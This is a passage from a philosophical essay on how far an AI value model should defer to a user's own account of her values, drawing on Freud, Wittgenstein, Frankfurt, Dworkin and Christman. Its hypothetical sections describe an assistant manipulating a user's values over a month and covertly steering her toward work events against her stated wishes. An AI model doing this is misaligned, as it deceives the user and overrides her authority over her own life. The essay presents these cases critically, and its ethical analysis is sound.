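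Rothstein's objection weakens that experiment, but it doesn't restore a patient's authority about causes. Ines may sincerely believe that she rewrote her post because the first draft was clumsy, when she would have left it alone if her boss weren't going to read it. To find out, we would need to compare posts her boss can see with posts he can't. Her agreement with either explanation wouldn't be enough. Grünbaum similarly argues in *The Role of the Case Study Method in the Foundations of Psychoanalysis* that even if analysts had no influence on their patients, Freud's method of free association couldn't show what had caused a neurosis.

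### The parts of Freud's reply that survive

Freud was right that one plain answer seldom settles anything, and that what a person does next can be more informative. He also called a construction a conjecture that awaits examination, and said that analysts shouldn't argue with a patient who denies it. A company that builds models of people's values could sensibly adopt all of this.

He thought a "no" was worth even less than a "yes", but that isn't true as a general rule. When people agree to almost anything, a "no" is more informative. Indirect confirmation is good evidence only with controls that he didn't use. Grünbaum insisted that scientists decide what a theory predicts before they know whether the prediction is true. An analyst should therefore say which memories would support a construction, and which would count against it, before the patient starts remembering.

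A comparison group would show how strongly a new memory supports a summary. Suppose a company shows some users their real summaries and others reversed ones, and asks everyone for an example from their lives. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second find a fitting example, finding one raises the chance that a summary is correct from 50% to only 54%. The rates could be this close because most people who care about both work and family can think of times when they put each one first. If the company counts only examples that it described in advance and that a relative confirms, the rates might be 50% and 10%, and an example would raise the chance to 83%. These percentages are invented too, but they show why Freud needed to know how often wrong constructions produced convincing memories.

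### Reasons that need the person's agreement

So far a person's answer has been evidence about something that was already true or false, but some philosophers give it a larger role. Jürgen Habermas, as Von Eckardt explains, held that a psychoanalytic interpretation is valid only if the people it describes come to recognise themselves in it. He didn't think they disproved it by rejecting it, because their resistance might be too strong for them to accept it. Grünbaum objected that Freud never gave patients this privilege, since he was willing to keep a construction even when the patient denied it.

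Ludwig Wittgenstein cared about assent for a different reason. According to *Wittgenstein on Freud's ‘abominable mess’*, he was complaining that Freud confused reasons with causes. We can investigate the cause of someone's behaviour by experiment, without asking them. But in the lectures his students wrote down, Wittgenstein said that finding someone's reason involves getting their agreement. By "reason" he sometimes meant what people say when asked why they did something, and at other times what an experience turns out to mean to them when they think about it further.

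Suppose a friend suggests that Ines rewrote her post because she wanted it to sound like her late father, and Ines says, "Yes, that's it." Her answer is more like recognising a word she was searching for, once somebody offers it, than reporting the result of an experiment. If she had said, "No, that's not it," the friend could hardly insist that the rewriting had meant this to her.

Wittgenstein also protested when Freud overruled a patient's account of her own experience. A woman had called a dream about flowers beautiful, and Freud gave it a sexual meaning. *Wittgenstein on Freud's Interpretation of Dreams* quotes Wittgenstein calling this interpretation "bawdy from A to Z". In his lectures he added that the dream was beautiful, whatever associations Freud found, and that Freud had cheated the patient.

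But he didn't think that assent proved an interpretation true. He noticed that Freud sometimes called an interpretation right because it satisfied the patient, and at other times because the doctor knew better. He also said that when analysis leads people to say what they had "really" thought, that is persuasion rather than discovery. Assent may be necessary before we call something a person's reason, but people can assent to reasons they never had. People in the choice blindness experiments, for example, gave fluent reasons for answers they had never chosen.

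### Frankfurt's addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explains how a desire can move someone who does not stand by it. He distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Having a second-order volition means wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act.

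He imagines an addict who wants the drug but also wants to stay clean, and who wants the second desire to win. When the craving wins, this unwilling addict can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug, because he identifies with the desire to stay clean. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to be moved by it. A third addict, the "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires wins.

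A system that recorded only drug use would describe all three people identically. It would predict their behavior well, but an assistant that ordered drugs for all of them would serve only the willing addict's considered wishes. Likewise, Ines might be drawn to work dinners but want to act on her love for her family instead. "Recognition matters more to you" would then be true of what moves her, but not of what she identifies with.

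A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to understand them better by feeling their craving, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, someone who tells a value model "I'd like to feel more ambitious" may not be asking it to find her a more demanding job.

Iason Gabriel applies a related idea to whole societies in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues against simply matching AI to what people choose, because people sometimes choose things that harm themselves or others. They also disagree deeply about morality, so he thinks designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of trying to establish which moral theory is true. Endorsement indicates that the principles are good, and it is also part of what entitles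 anyone to build them into systems that affect everybody.

A single person's endorsement has a narrower role in Gabriel's account than in Frankfurt's. Ines can decide which of her own desires she stands by, but she can't settle by herself which principles should govern an assistant that millions of people use. Even about her own values, it's sometimes hard to accept that her word should be final.

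### Thirty work dinners and a denial

Suppose Ines has had to choose between work and family thirty times in three years, and has chosen work every time. Her rent was never at stake, and her boss wouldn't have minded if she had stayed away. She still says family comes first.

Frankfurt's theory allows that she could be right, since the unwilling addict also keeps doing what he disowns. But the addict struggles against it, and may throw the drug away, ask friends for help or hate himself afterwards. If Ines has never regretted a work dinner, tried to leave one early or planned to do things differently, it's harder to believe that she wants her love for her family to guide what she does, and she may only want to be someone who wants that.

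This limits the authority of her statement. On Frankfurt's view, the desire she identifies with is what counts, and her statement is a report of that desire, which can be mistaken. A defender of the person's authority can therefore admit that Ines may be wrong about what she stands by, without letting whoever has counted her dinners decide the question.

Offering her a calendar that automatically declines work events on family evenings would help test her denial. If she turns it on and leaves it on when an awards dinner comes up, her denial was probably sincere and the thirty dinners were a poor guide to what she endorses. If she switches it off every time, her denial looks more like a description of who she wishes she were. Even then, she may have found it harder to change than she expected, as the unwilling addict does.

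### Talked into it

Suppose that Ines really puts family first, and that her assistant spends a month persuading her otherwise. Every evening it praises her ambition and describes her concern for her sister as guilt. By the end she wants recognition, wants to act on that desire, and is grateful to the assistant for showing her who she is. Her desires now agree at every level of Frankfurt's structure, so she seems to identify completely with the new value.

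Requiring her to have a third-order desire that approves of the second-order one wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant could shape that desire too, and the same question would arise at every level. The philosopher Gary Watson argued that what matters is what a person values, not how many levels of desire they have. That doesn't help much here, because the assistant has changed what she values. Frankfurt later accepted that, for moral responsibility, it doesn't matter how people came to be wholeheartedly behind a desire. That may be a reasonable view about whom to blame, but it would be a terrible rule for a company that profits from what its users come to want.

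Other defenders of the person's authority therefore add conditions on how the endorsement came about. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), requires "procedural independence", meaning that other people's influence must not have subverted the person's ability to reflect. Education and good arguments can improve that ability, whereas deception and hypnosis bypass it. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) asks whether the person would have resisted developing a desire if they had paid attention to the process. Nothing must have prevented them from reflecting on it, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

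To apply Christman's test, the company could show Ines what the assistant did during the month. She might learn that it had tried several descriptions of her and repeated the ones that kept her talking longest. If she then says she wouldn't have gone along with it if she had known, her endorsement fails the test. Her change of mind would probably pass if a friend had instead openly argued that she was neglecting her career, and she still found the argument good after hearing the other side.

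The test is harder to apply if the assistant has also persuaded her to approve of its methods. Christman's requirement that nothing prevent reflection is meant to deal with this, but somebody has to judge whether it was met. If the company is the judge, it can dismiss any inconvenient endorsement as manipulated and any inconvenient denial as self-deceived, so the scientist's complaint against Freud would apply to the company too.

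Judging the procedure instead of the answer reduces this danger. An outsider can check whether the assistant hid its purpose, whether Ines heard the case against its description, whether she had time to think, and whether she could refuse without losing anything. These checks don't depend on which value she chose, and they should apply equally to a "yes" and a "no", because a company that investigates only the answers it dislikes will bias the results toward the ones it wanted.

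### What a denial proves and what it decides

Ines's denial can be weak evidence and still be binding. Doctors already work with this distinction. A surgeon may be nearly certain that a patient will regret refusing an operation, but if the patient is a competent adult who understands the risks, the surgeon can't operate without their permission, even if the prediction is right.

For a value model, what a "no" proves depends on what the system has claimed:

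| The assistant's claim about Ines | What her "no" proves | What her "no" should decide |
|---|---|---|
| She went to fourteen work dinners this year | Little, if her calendar lists fourteen | Whether the assistant may keep using that record |
| Praise makes her work longer hours | Little, because people often misjudge causes | Whether the assistant may use praise to motivate her |
| She rewrote her post to impress her boss | More, unless she has a reason to hide it | Whether the assistant may write the next one to impress him |
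| She wants work events to come first | A great deal, if she has thought about it freely | What the assistant puts in her calendar |

The entries in the last column don't depend on how accurate the model is, because it is Ines's life and she has to live with the results. Letting a system overrule her whenever it was confident enough would also give the most power to the most overconfident systems. Their designers could treat her objections as further evidence of resistance, and she would have no way to stop them.

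Her authority has limits. She can't make a false record true by denying it, and she can't authorise the assistant to harm someone else. She may also bind herself in advance, such as by telling the assistant on Sunday to hold her to her sister's dinner even if she tries to cancel on Thursday. If the assistant makes cancelling difficult, it is going against what she says on Thursday but following her own instruction from Sunday. A prediction that she will be glad later doesn't give the assistant the same permission.

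An assistant can also act against a denial without openly overruling it. After Ines says that family comes first, it could keep listing work events at the top and reminding her of them twice as often, because its model still predicts that she will go. She would probably attend more of them, which would make its predictions look more accurate. To respect her answer, the company has to stop the assistant from steering her this way, even while its researchers still doubt that she is right about herself.
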